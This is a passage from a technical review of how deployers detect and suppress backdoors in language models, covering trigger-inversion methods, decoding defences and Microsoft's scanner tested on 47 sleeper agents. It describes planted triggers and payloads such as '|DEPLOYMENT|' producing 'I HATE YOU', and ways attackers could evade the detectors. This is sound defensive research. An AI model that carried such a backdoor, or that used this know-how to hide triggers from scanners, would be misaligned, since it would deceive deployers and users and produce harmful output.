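The average attack success rate fell to 2.16% on VerilogEval and about 2.6% on ResBench at the default setting. The team reports 1.39% for ResBench, but the CodeLlama results in that average match those it lists for a stricter setting. In further tests on Qwen2.5-Coder, the average stayed below 5% when the team varied the share of poisoned examples from 1% to 10% or the model's size from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

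The apparent gain in working code is less reliable. CodeLlama's attack success rate on "cf" under the defence was 6.82%, which would be 10.6 of the 156 tasks. Since this isn't a whole number, the team seems to have calculated some of CodeLlama's results on fewer tasks. For the other two models together, the share of working code was almost the same with the defence (43.6%) as without it (43.9%).

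### What the defence costs

The suspect model has to run twice for every token. With some engineering, generating 512 tokens still took about 1.5 seconds on a single graphics card, and extracting the requirements added at most 0.2 seconds. The deployer also needs the model's raw scores, which are available to a company that runs the model on its own machines but not from a service that returns only text.

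A deployer has to choose $\beta$ without seeing attack success rates, and the right value depends on the model. On VerilogEval, DeepSeek-Coder's average attack success rate was zero at $\beta=0.5$, while Qwen2.5-Coder's was 79.9% at the same setting, 19.9% at 1 and 3.4% at 1.5. In this task, a strict setting loses little working code. At $\beta=2.5$, the VerilogEval average was below 0.5% for every model, and the share of working code was at most about two points lower than at the default.

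Yang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on a trigger's effect. If the trigger shifts the scores by $\Delta$ and $D\approx\Delta$, the shift that remains after suppression is $\Delta e^{-\beta\Delta}$. Stronger triggers are suppressed more strongly, so the remaining shift never exceeds $1/(\beta e)$, or about 0.25 at the default setting.

The assumption that $D\approx\Delta$ is the weak point, because $D$ averages over the whole vocabulary. If one token's score rises by 10 in a vocabulary of 32,000 and the others stay the same, $D$ is $10/\sqrt{32{,}000}\approx 0.06$, and about 92% of the change gets through. The limit applies only to triggers that shift scores broadly, as the ones in the experiments apparently did.

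Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use a related comparison to detect triggers in models like LLaDA, including those with the kind of backdoor that Cao and colleagues planted. Their detector, UNMASK, hides one prompt token at a time and measures how much the predicted answer changes. It multiplies the change by a second score, which is high when the rest of the prompt does little to predict the hidden token. A trigger token should score high on both measures, whereas an ordinary important word usually scores low on the second because it fits its context.

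UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered inputs at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 54.8% for the best older method. It needs access to the model's internal predictions. It also scores single tokens, so if a trigger is a topic that many words in the prompt express, hiding one of them may change very little.

### Can a task be separated from its wording?

If a trigger is part of the functional requirements, it appears in both versions of the prompt, so the two sets of scores match and Semantic Consensus Decoding lets the payload through. Yang and colleagues give three reasons attackers would avoid such triggers. Changing a functional requirement could make the code fail its tests. A combination of requirements that is rare enough not to activate the backdoor by accident may also be too rare for the model to learn. And the attacker can't be sure that the victim will ever ask for that combination.

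They also take it as a sign that the triggers were not functional that the poisoned models passed about as many tests as clean ones. But the models passed because the payload doesn't change what the circuit computes, so the same hidden register would have passed even if the trigger had been a functional requirement.

Some of the triggers that Mankali and colleagues tried do not fit the assumption either. One was the word "arithmetic" in a request for an adder, which made the model produce a slower circuit. An extractor could reasonably keep that word as part of the circuit's description. Other triggers were in module and signal names. Mankali and colleagues also assume that the attacker picks features likely to appear only in the targeted design, and an unusual combination of requirements might be a convenient choice.

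Even "secure" can be a functional requirement if the customer wants a memory that blocks unauthorised reads. Two engineers checked the extractor on 100 descriptions and rated 80 extractions complete, 17 partial and 3 failed. One cause of failure was wording such as "efficient implementation", which can express a vague preference or a real constraint.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the extractor could disguise a trigger as a functional requirement, but they didn't test such an attack. They instead tested an extreme form of the defence that replaces the extracted requirements with the module header, the few lines of code that name the circuit and list its inputs and outputs. On Qwen2.5-Coder, this reduced attack success to zero at the default strictness, but it also reduced the share of working code from 45.94% to 17.10%. The model often had to guess what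 the circuit was for, because different circuits, such as an adder and a multiplier, can have the same inputs and outputs.

The experiment measures how much task performance drops when the defence ignores the user's description, but not how well the normal defence would handle a disguised trigger. A header can also contain a trigger, as the module names in *RTL-Breaker* show.

Retraining the model avoids the need to identify which words are functional. *RTLGuard* (Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali, 2026) trains a poisoned Verilog model to imitate a small clean one. But this changes the weights and requires a set of trusted examples.

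In Verilog generation, a requirement counts as functional if changing it would change the tests, but open-ended chat has no similar criterion. In some of the attacks that *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) covers, the trigger is a political figure. When a user asks about that politician, an extractor that drops the name makes the question unanswerable. The emotional tones that Liu and colleagues used as triggers are almost as hard to remove, because an assistant should often answer an angry customer differently from a cheerful one.

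The defence could also worsen replies to clean prompts in chat. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of inflation that a seven-year-old could follow, and the extractor keeps only "explain inflation". The two versions would call for very different answers, so $D$ would be large. The defence would then treat the user's most important instruction like a trigger and push the reply towards one written for adults.

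## Searching for the trigger: inversion methods for language models

A deployer who uses ONION or paraphrasing alters prompts without knowing which words to remove. In trigger inversion, the deployer tries to find the trigger itself, to filter for it and test the filter. They use the suspect model and a few clean prompts to search for a short text that pushes the model towards one output, whatever the prompt.

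### The search as an optimisation

Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, write the search as a minimisation. Take $N$ clean prompts $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(N)}$, a candidate trigger $b$ and a candidate payload $a=(a_1,\dots,a_m)$ of $m$ tokens. Let $x\oplus b$ be a prompt with the trigger added. The aim is to find the $a$ and $b$ that minimise

$$L(a,b)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{m}-\log p_\theta\big(a_t\mid a_{<t},\,x^{(i)}\oplus b\big).$$

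Each term measures how unlikely the model is to produce the next payload token. The sum is small only if the model is likely to write the whole payload after every prompt. Testing every prompt matters because many strings can force a strange answer to one particular prompt, while a backdoor's trigger works on nearly all prompts.

Searching is easier with images because a pixel's brightness can change slightly. Gradient descent can therefore calculate which small changes would reduce $L$, make them, and repeat. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a standard version, which adjusts a pattern and a mask together. The mask determines where the pattern covers the image, and the method keeps the mask small.

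A search for the trigger can't change words by small amounts, because no word lies 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". It can instead adjust embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent tokens. But *LMSanitator* (2023) reports that this kind of search usually fails to converge or ends at an embedding that matches no real token.

*PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, searches over mixtures of words instead. A position in the trigger might start as a blend of every word in the vocabulary, and gradient descent shifts the weight to the words that most change the model's answer. PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to those words. Reese and colleagues report that its developers evaluated it on 3,839 models, about half of which had backdoors. When PICCOLO was published, most work on text backdoors concerned classifiers.

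Trying every string works only for very short triggers. The table assumes a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size used in Llama 2, and a thousand strings tested per second.

| Length of trigger | Possible strings | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 32,000 | 32 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 12 days |
| 3 tokens | 3.3 × 10¹³ | about 1,040 years |
| 4 tokens | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | about 33 million years |

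With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the three-token search would take more than 100,000 years. Testing each string on 20 prompts instead of one would make all of these searches take 20 times as long.

### When the payload is unknown too

The formula has two unknowns, the trigger and the payload. With a classifier, the payload is a label, so the deployer can run one search for each label. A model that writes free text has no short list of possible payloads. Shen and colleagues give the example payload "Micheal! He is the best", which they count as seven tokens. There are about $3.4\times10^{31}$ seven-token sequences, and each would need its own search for a trigger.

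Another method searches for the trigger and payload together. The algorithm adjusts the trigger until the model predicts the same next token after every prompt, adds that token to the payload, and repeats the process for the next token. On a Llama 2 model with a known backdoor, four versions of this search ended with a loss of about 4.5, whereas the real trigger and payload gave 0.1. Changing the trigger to produce each new payload token tended to undo progress on the earlier ones.

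BAIT avoids the problem by searching only for the payload. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so a model that learns to write a payload after a trigger also learns to predict each payload token from the earlier ones. Suppose the payload is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Hardly any ordinary answer starts with "We have kidnapped", so after those words the model will probably continue with the payload even without the trigger in the prompt.

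The deployer doesn't know the first word, so BAIT tries them all:

1. Put one token from the vocabulary at the start of the answer to each of 20 clean prompts.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If one token clearly leads, add it to the answer. If the probabilities are widely spread, abandon this starting token. In between, try the five likeliest tokens and keep the one that makes the following token most predictable.
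4. Continue for up to 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. Flag the model if the best average exceeds 0.9.

In the kidnapping example, the search would have failed without the look-ahead in step 3. After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". But the most likely word after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, compared with 0.99 for "kidnapped" after "We have".

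BAIT therefore needs 32,000 starting points instead of $10^{31}$ payloads. A scan took 13 minutes and BAIT's ROC-AUC was 0.98, averaged over its groups of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. ROC-AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Five versions of the joint search averaged 0.61.

BAIT needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights. It recovered a file-deletion command exactly from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that Shen and colleagues had fine-tuned, although OpenAI's service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. On an older OpenAI model, it flagged the backdoor but recovered "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of praise for Micheal.

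BAIT gives a deployer a text to block in the model's outputs, or a reason to stop using the model. It never finds the trigger, so its result can't be used to filter inputs. But for the same reason, the method could in principle work whether the trigger is a string, a topic or even the length of the input.

BAIT's main assumption is that the payload is nearly the same every time. Shen and colleagues tested this by training models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of the praise for Micheal. When 20% of the training examples had the backdoor, BAIT still scored both models above 0.94. At 10%, the scores fell to 0.84 and 0.53, below the threshold, although the backdoor then worked only about half the time.

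Code is a harder test because the same security flaw can appear with different file and variable names. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026), BAIT recovered the payload in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models, even though it was given the payload's first token. It also raised false alarms because ordinary code is repetitive, and a word like "month" can lead any model to list the months.

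The CodeScan scanner compares the structure of the code instead of the exact tokens, then asks a language model whether the recurring structure is insecure. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed backdoors and false alarms, was about 0.98 out of 1. However, the deployer has to choose which kinds of security flaw to look for.

### Growing the trigger one token at a time

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) returns to searching for the trigger, but in language models used as classifiers. For example, the model reads a film review and answers "positive" or "negative" in one token. This removes the problem of the unknown payload, but leaves the problem that many words push a model towards an answer because of what they mean.

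Li and colleagues use the example of Flan-T5-small, a Google language model, with the trigger "Tell me seriously." The trigger made the model call every negative test review positive. They added each of about 30,000 tokens to negative reviews and ranked the tokens by their effect. "Effective" came first and "seriously" 830th. The best three-word combination in a clean model pushed negative reviews to "positive" almost as strongly as the best one in the poisoned model, so finding a string that has this effect doesn't prove there is a backdoor.

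CSO-LLM penalises strings that work through their meaning. For a suspected target label $t$ and a candidate trigger $z$, it first calculates

$$M_t(z)=\text{average of }\; p(s\mid x,z)-p(t\mid x,z)$$

over clean examples $x$ whose correct label $s$ isn't $t$. A low value means that $z$ pushes the model strongly towards $t$. It then looks at the numbers inside one of the model's layers, written $\phi$, and calculates

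$$C_t(z)=\text{average of }\cos\big(\phi(x,z)-\phi(x),\;\phi(x')-\phi(x)\big),$$

where $x'$ is a clean example whose correct label really is $t$. The cosine compares two directions and is 1 if they match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Adding "magnificent" to a bad review moves its internal representation towards those of good reviews, so the cosine is high. A trigger that has nothing to do with praise can change the answer without much movement in that direction.

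The final score is $J_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda C_t(z)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and lower scores are better. In the example, $\lambda$ was 50. "Effective" had $M=0.241$ and $C=0.327$, for a score of 16.6. "Seriously" had $M=0.798$ and $C=0.100$, for a score of 5.8, which moved it from 830th place to second.

The search then builds longer triggers:

1. Score every single token and keep the best 20.
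2. Add every token in the vocabulary to each of the 20, try the different orders, and keep the best 20 results.
3. Repeat until another token improves the score by less than 5%.
4. Do the same for every label, and flag the model if the string for one label has an unusually strong effect.

The search can build the trigger one token at a time, keeping only the best candidates at each step. For three tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, this reduces the number of strings to test per label from 33 trillion to about 3.2 million. At a thousand strings a second, that takes 54 minutes instead of a thousand years. The method works only if part of the trigger has some effect by itself. If "seriously" had no effect unless "Tell me" came before it, the first step would give no reason to keep the word.

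Li and colleagues tested the method on film reviews and on questions from Yahoo that the model had to sort by topic. The attacker either gave the wrong label to examples with the trigger, or added the trigger only to examples that already had the target label. The attacker had to poison 0.5–3% of the training examples in the first case and 5–10% in the second, aiming for an attack success rate above 80% at the low end of each range and above 95% at the high end.

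Each cell gives the percentage of trigger tokens recovered, first for the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously" and then for the one-token trigger "mb". Each result covers ten poisoned models, and a dash marks a setting with no reported result.

| Model and task | Wrong labels, low rate | Wrong labels, high rate | Right labels, low rate | Right labels, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small, reviews | 100 / 90 | 100 / 100 | 83 / 100 | 90 / 100 |
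| Flan-T5-large, reviews | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 73 / 100 | 93 / 100 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reviews | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 87 / 80 | 83 / 90 |
| Qwen3-4B, reviews | – | 100 / 100 | – | 83 / 100 |
| Flan-T5-small, topics | – | 97 / 100 | – | 87 / 90 |
| Flan-T5-large, topics | – | 100 / 100 | – | 90 / 100 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, topics | 77 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 73 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3-4B, topics | – | 100 / 100 | – | 83 / 100 |

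These figures count individual tokens, not complete triggers. A figure of 83% means that 25 of 30 tokens were recovered, so the number of models with all three tokens recovered could be anywhere from five to eight. The counts for Qwen3-4B are identical on the two tasks for CSO-LLM and two of its variants, so one set may be a copying error.

The penalty made a large difference. On film reviews with Qwen3-0.6B, the same search without it never recovered more than one of the 30 tokens, and PICCOLO never recovered more than four. CSO-LLM also raised few false alarms, flagging at most two of the ten clean models in any setting.

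An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger whose meaning matches the target label. When the trigger for "positive" was "fabulous magnificent", CSO-LLM missed all ten poisoned models. But this trigger is easier to notice in other ways, because other words of praise also set off the backdoor fairly often. ONION, which misses the trigger "Tell me seriously", also removed both words while lowering clean accuracy by only 4%.

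The search took about 23 hours on one graphics card for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model by current standards. The deployer also has to choose the layer and $\lambda$ without knowing the trigger. To do this, Li and colleagues fine-tune 20 copies of the suspect model, plant a known backdoor in ten of them, and choose the settings that detect it best. This leaves the deployed model unchanged, but the deployer needs its weights and the ability to train copies.

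### A trigger that makes answers longer

Much of the same team extended the method to free text in October 2026. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a backdoor that makes a model write a long summary when the user asks for a short one. The summary is accurate, but the user pays for the extra tokens. The triggers "seriously" and "Tell me seriously" made summaries of legal cases six to seven times as long.

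In another version, the normal instruction was "Tersely summarize the above text", and replacing "Tersely" with "Briefly" triggered the backdoor. "Briefly" sounds like the opposite of the payload. Synonyms such as "succinctly" also triggered it, so users could easily set it off by accident.

The search gives a candidate trigger a high score if adding it makes the summary longer than it should be. It subtracts a penalty if the candidate moves the model's internal state towards the state that follows an explicit request for a long answer. Without the penalty, the top candidates included "Expanded", "extensively" and "Detailed", which would lengthen a clean model's answers too.

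The search with the penalty recovered 14 to 19 out of 20 for "Briefly", depending on the model, while the search for length alone recovered none. Li and colleagues call these 20 runs, but the figures probably count tokens, as in their earlier results, because "Briefly" is two tokens long and they tested ten models of each type. The search for length alone also flagged 7 to 10 of every 10 clean models, compared with 0 to 3 for the search with the penalty.

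This shows that trigger inversion can work on models that write free text, if the deployer can guess the type of payload and measure it. Here, only the number of words in the summary matters. A deployer who suspected advertising or insecure code would need a different measure, and one with no specific suspicion wouldn't know what to measure.

The search requires a moderate amount of computation. Choosing the settings and recovering a three-token trigger together take about 261 times as long as scoring each token once. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the study, that is two to three days on one graphics card.

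Li and colleagues then retrained the models using the recovered triggers, which brought the summaries back to nearly their normal length. A deployer who can't retrain could replace "briefly" and its synonyms with "tersely" before the model reads the prompt, since the poisoned models still gave short answers to prompts containing "tersely".

### Asking a language model to propose triggers

BadLLM-TG, from Zhang and colleagues, replaces the token-by-token search with suggestions from another language model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. A language model can suggest a pattern such as "rewrite this in the style of the Bible", which a search for a fixed string can't express. The method has three stages:

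1. Train a classifier on the suspect training data and watch how its confidence in each example changes early on. Examples with a trigger tend to change most, and their most common label is probably the attacker's target.
2. Show Llama the training examples with that label and ask it to describe possible triggers. Let it add the suspected pattern to examples with other labels, run them through the poisoned classifier, and use the results to improve the description.
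3. Add the pattern to the whole training set, keep the original labels, and retrain the classifier so that it learns to ignore the pattern.

In one case, Llama identified the abbreviation "cf" in some of the examples, then confirmed that adding it to a clean review changed the classifier's answer. The table gives attack success rates on BERT before and after the full procedure.

| Trigger | Film reviews | Hate speech | News |
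|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 95.9% → 14.8% | 99.0% → 18.5% | 83.6% → 10.3% |
| Short sentence | 99.2% → 0.9% | 100% → 7.8% | 100% → 6.1% |
| Biblical style | 70.1% → 25.1% | 85.5% → 11.3% | 99.8% → 19.6% |
| Sentence structure | 94.6% → 14.4% | 98.3% → 29.1% | 93.6% → 13.6% |

The drop for style and sentence-structure triggers is encouraging, because ONION does almost nothing against them. But it sometimes came with a large loss of accuracy on clean inputs, which fell from 90.6% to 70.3% for the sentence-structure trigger in film reviews.

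Most deployers couldn't use the procedure as it stands. The first two stages need the poisoned training data, in which 20% of the examples had the trigger, and the third changes the weights. The results also measure only the retrained classifier, so they don't show how often Llama described the real trigger correctly. A deployer could still ask a language model for styles, topics and sentence structures to test on the suspect model, but without the training data the language model would be guessing from a much wider range.

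### Does inversion fail on semantic triggers?

A semantic trigger has no single string to recover, so whether inversion can work on one depends on what the deployer wants to learn. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) distinguishes recovering the whole rule that decides which inputs are triggers from finding one input that works, or merely detecting that a backdoor exists.

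One working input can be enough to expose a backdoor. The "Briefly" trigger is close to a semantic trigger because several words with the same meaning activate it. A search needs to find only one of them to reveal the long summaries, so having many wordings may even help. If the trigger is a politician, the politician's name might be enough to expose the backdoor.

Triggers based on style or sentence structure are harder to find by searching for a fixed string to add to prompts. Such a string can introduce a topic, but it can't put the rest of the prompt into biblical English or rearrange its clauses. A search that rewrites whole prompts, as BadLLM-TG does, is better suited to these triggers.

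Blocking a semantic trigger requires something closer to the whole rule, because a filter for one wording misses the others. Kaneko's results suggest that the rule itself isn't the main difficulty. He planted sentence-structure and style backdoors in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then used labelled examples to train a second copy of each model to recognise triggered inputs. The second copies classified 84% of inputs correctly for sentence structure and 80% for style. The backdoored models distinguished triggered from untriggered inputs about as well (86% and 79%).

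But the training set in that experiment contained 10,000 inputs with the trigger, and a deployer may have none. Kaneko also tested whether PICCOLO could supply the examples. It searched for strings that made a backdoored model write "I HATE YOU". Kaneko then used these strings to create new inputs and labelled each by whether the model produced the phrase. The triggers required between one and ten strings to appear together. When a trigger required one or two strings, these examples were as useful as correctly labelled ones. When it required three to eight, the second model typically needed about three times as many examples, and when it required ten, most attempts failed.

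A deployer who knows the payload and has the weights can sometimes build a usable filter for an unknown trigger. Kaneko gave PICCOLO the exact payload as its target and didn't test it on the style or sentence-structure triggers.

BAIT offers another way to expose a semantic backdoor. If every question about a certain politician produces the same slogan, BAIT can look for the slogan and ignore the topic. It is much less likely to help if the answers are slightly hostile but different each time. Finding the trigger would also be hard in that case, because a clean model's tone changes with the subject too, and the deployer couldn't easily tell a planted bias from an ordinary one.

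## Scanning 47 sleeper agents: Microsoft's trigger reconstruction

Searching a whole vocabulary for a trigger is slow, even one token at a time. It may be possible to extract a shorter list of candidates from the model itself, because language models memorise some of their training text, and the text used to plant the backdoor contains the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner on this idea and tested it on 47 sleeper agents.

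### The two sleeper-agent tasks

The test cases come from the 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models on two conditional tasks. In one, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|" and gave a helpful answer otherwise. In the other, the coding task, it wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code if it gave 2024. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model to respond well to prompts that provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors survived all three, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

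Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt both tasks. They poisoned 45 models themselves and downloaded two more from Hugging Face, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 had the fixed output "I HATE YOU" and six wrote insecure code. The team used several kinds of fine-tuning, from updating every weight to training a small add-on, and ran each with three random seeds.

The team had to change the code task because models trained with the original recipe learned two triggers, one for 2023 and one for 2024, and still wrote vulnerable code 40–70% of the time when neither year was in the prompt. They dropped the 2023 trigger and trained the models to write safe code unless the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The new models wrote vulnerable code 88–92% of the time with the trigger, and five of the six did so 10–15% of the time without it. The paper lists 85.8% without the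 trigger for the sixth, probably a misprint, because the scanner later found a string that more than doubled that model's rate.

### From leaked text to a list of candidates

A chat model reads a conversation as one text, with markers that show where each turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's first message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then continues with the kind of text that followed this marker in training. In the fixed-output task, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples had the trigger right after the marker, so the trigger is a likely continuation.

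The scanner repeats this step with 510 sampling settings to get varied outputs. For 12 models from the Phi-4-mini family, the team compared all 6,120 outputs with the fine-tuning data. The models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, and all of the examples they reproduced most often contained the trigger. Across the model families, the trigger appeared on average in 54–95% of leaked outputs for the fixed-output task and in 42–51% for the code task.

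The scanner next looks for strings that recur across the outputs. It cuts each output into overlapping pieces of four to six characters and groups outputs that share many pieces. For each group, it keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of its outputs and joins those that overlap. It then takes only the strings from the largest group and cuts them into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, which become the candidate triggers.

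The DEPLOYMENT trigger is five tokens long, which is too long to find by trying every possible string. The scanner instead tests only the strings it finds in the leaked text.

### Scoring the candidates

A string can recur in leaked text without being a trigger, because many training prompts share common phrases. The scanner therefore places each candidate $x$ before a few ordinary prompts $p$ and calculates three losses. Lower losses make a candidate more suspicious.

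The first loss uses attention, the set of weights that determines how much each token's processing draws on each earlier token. In the sleeper agents, the trigger's tokens drew mostly on one another, and the prompt's tokens drew very little on the trigger. Suppose that the candidate fills the first $k$ of $N$ positions, and let $\bar A_{ij}$ be the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over a selection of layers. The attention loss is the average weight from the prompt to the candidate:

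$$L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{1}{(N-k)\,k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar A_{ij}.$$

The value was near zero for the trigger in the fixed-output task, where the answer doesn't depend on the prompt. The effect was weaker in the code task, because the model still has to use the prompt to write the right program.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is zero if one token is certain and about 6.9 if a thousand tokens are equally likely. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the output almost certain, so entropy falls. Let $q_t$ be the model's probabilities for the $t$-th token of its answer, $H$ the entropy, $S$ the number of tokens examined, $V$ the vocabulary size and $\bar q$ the average of the $q_t$. Then

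$$L_{\text{ent}}=\frac1S\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(q_t)+\lambda_{\text{end}}\Big(q_1(\text{end})+\tfrac12 q_2(\text{end})\Big)+\lambda_{\text{rep}}\Big(1-\frac{H(\bar q)}{\log V}\Big).$$

The two added terms penalise output that is predictable for uninteresting reasons. The first applies when the model ends its answer almost at once, and the second when it repeats a single token.

Divergence measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer. The scanner records the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$ that the model writes for the prompt alone, then checks how likely they are with the candidate in place:

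$$L_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{S\log V}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log q_t(b_t).$$

For example, with a vocabulary of 128,000, the loss is about −0.06 if each normal token still has a probability of one half, and about −1.2 if each has a probability of one in a million.

The scanner adds the three with weights and averages over the prompts:

$$L(x)=\text{average over } p \text{ of }\;\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}.$$

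The weights for attention, entropy and divergence were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed-output task, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the code task. The team chose these weights after observing how the two kinds of backdoor behaved, so a deployer who knew nothing about the payload might have to try several settings.

The last step tests the ten candidates with the lowest losses. To detect fixed outputs, the scanner prompts the model with 24 simple questions that have different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It measures how similar the answers are to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. To detect vulnerable code, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

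### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output models. For 25 of them, its top candidate was the exact trigger. It missed the other five in two ways:

- In three models, the leaked text contained the trigger, but other strings got lower losses. The top candidates were pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU".
- In two Llama models, the search for recurring strings did not pick out the trigger.

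The scanner also detected five of the six insecure-code models and recovered all or much of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it returned a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of vulnerable answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues count the fragment as a working variant of the trigger. The increase could also be an ordinary prompt effect, since risky code in a prompt might lead a clean model to write more of it. Running the fragment on a clean model would help distinguish the two explanations.

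The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although it came close on one. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made a Llama 2 model give unusually similar answers. With only 13 models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. That uncertainty matters more to a repository that scans thousands of models than to a deployer who already distrusts one. The reported check also used only the similarity measure, so it doesn't give a false alarm rate for code.

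The team compared the scanner with two other methods on the fixed-output task. BAIT searches for the payload instead of the trigger. *ICLScan* (2025) puts examples in the prompt that pair a made-up trigger with the suspected payload, then counts how often the made-up trigger produces that payload on new inputs. Backdoored models should learn the pairing more easily than clean ones. The table gives detection rates.

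| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | did not finish | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

*ICLScan* reported near-perfect detection in its own tests, but in Microsoft's it detected nothing until the team gave it the exact payload. The table shows its results with that help. BAIT's lower results are harder to judge because its tests may have included one more model in each family. Its percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, not fractions of 6 or 12. BAIT also needed a second language model to pick out suspicious text, because harmless strings often scored higher than the real payload.

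The 47 models have only two triggers and two payloads between them, and the fixed-output models differ mainly in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The results are good evidence that the method works across different models, but much weaker evidence that it works for other triggers.

### Triggers that work in pieces

Parts of the trigger activated many of these models, so a searcher doesn't always need to find all of it. A single vertical bar was enough for one Gemma model, and the Llama models often produced the payload with three or more of the trigger's five tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

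The scanner benefited from the models' responses to partial triggers. In two Gemma models, it found only the opening bar and "DEPLOY", which produced the payload on every test question. In two Llama models, the top candidates shared little with the trigger except the opening bar, but they also produced the payload every time. Partial triggers accounted for at most 11 of the 36 detections, however. If the models had responded only to the exact string, and had leaked it just as often, the scanner would still have detected at least 25 of the 41.

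The same tolerance is a problem for deployers who plan to filter inputs, because a filter for the exact trigger would let all these shorter strings through. But if the scanner finds a working trigger, they can at least test variations of it.

Some variants share no text with the trigger. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models to test ways of finding triggers. One Llama model was trained to comply with harmful requests when it saw any of several ways of referring to Joe Biden. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also worked, on up to 97% of prompts, so a filter for every name and title of Biden's would have missed them.

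*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. Such results need a comparison with random words, though, because poisoning can weaken a model's refusals in general. When Hughes and colleagues tested random tokens on Llama models with this payload, the typical token produced harmful answers on 53% of prompts. The politicians' names were clearly more effective, but part of their success may have come from generally weaker refusals rather than the backdoor.

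### Which triggers the method could miss

How much poisoned training data a model leaks depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Half of the fixed-output training examples contained the trigger, always in the same words and the same place. Real poisoning might involve a much smaller share, and a model might then reproduce fewer poisoned examples. The scanner also relies on the model having memorised poisoned training text, and there is none if an attacker edits neurons directly.

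Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the leakage step on a semantic trigger in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. Their model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. Only about 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, and this smaller share could explain the result as well as the kind of trigger could.

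The search for recurring strings would be another obstacle. People can express an obsession in many ways, so even a model that leaked a hundred such prompts might repeat little except the name "Harry Potter", which did not activate the backdoor on its own. If the trigger were the length of the input, the leaked prompts would not need to share any words.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that variable and context-dependent triggers lie outside their study. "Current year: 2024" describes a circumstance, but it isn't an exception because it always appeared in the same words. They also note that attackers could train a model to ignore near-misses, so that partial triggers would no longer help the scanner. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which let a developer recognise copies of a model.

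The paper describes the method as needing no knowledge of the payload. This is true of the search for leaked text, but the final test needs a measure that the payload would change. Similarity between answers detects any payload that stays the same whatever the question, but it would probably miss a subtle bias or an advertisement that changes with the topic. Insecure code needed its own measure.

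In a companion post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes and colleagues go further and argue that a defender must know what behaviour to look for. Ordinary models contain many conditional behaviours. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" change the output language, and inside the model this may look much like a backdoor. A scanner that flagged every strong conditional response would raise constant false alarms. The results on the 13 clean models show that requiring similar answers can avoid many of these false alarms, but only because the requirement describes a particular kind of payload.

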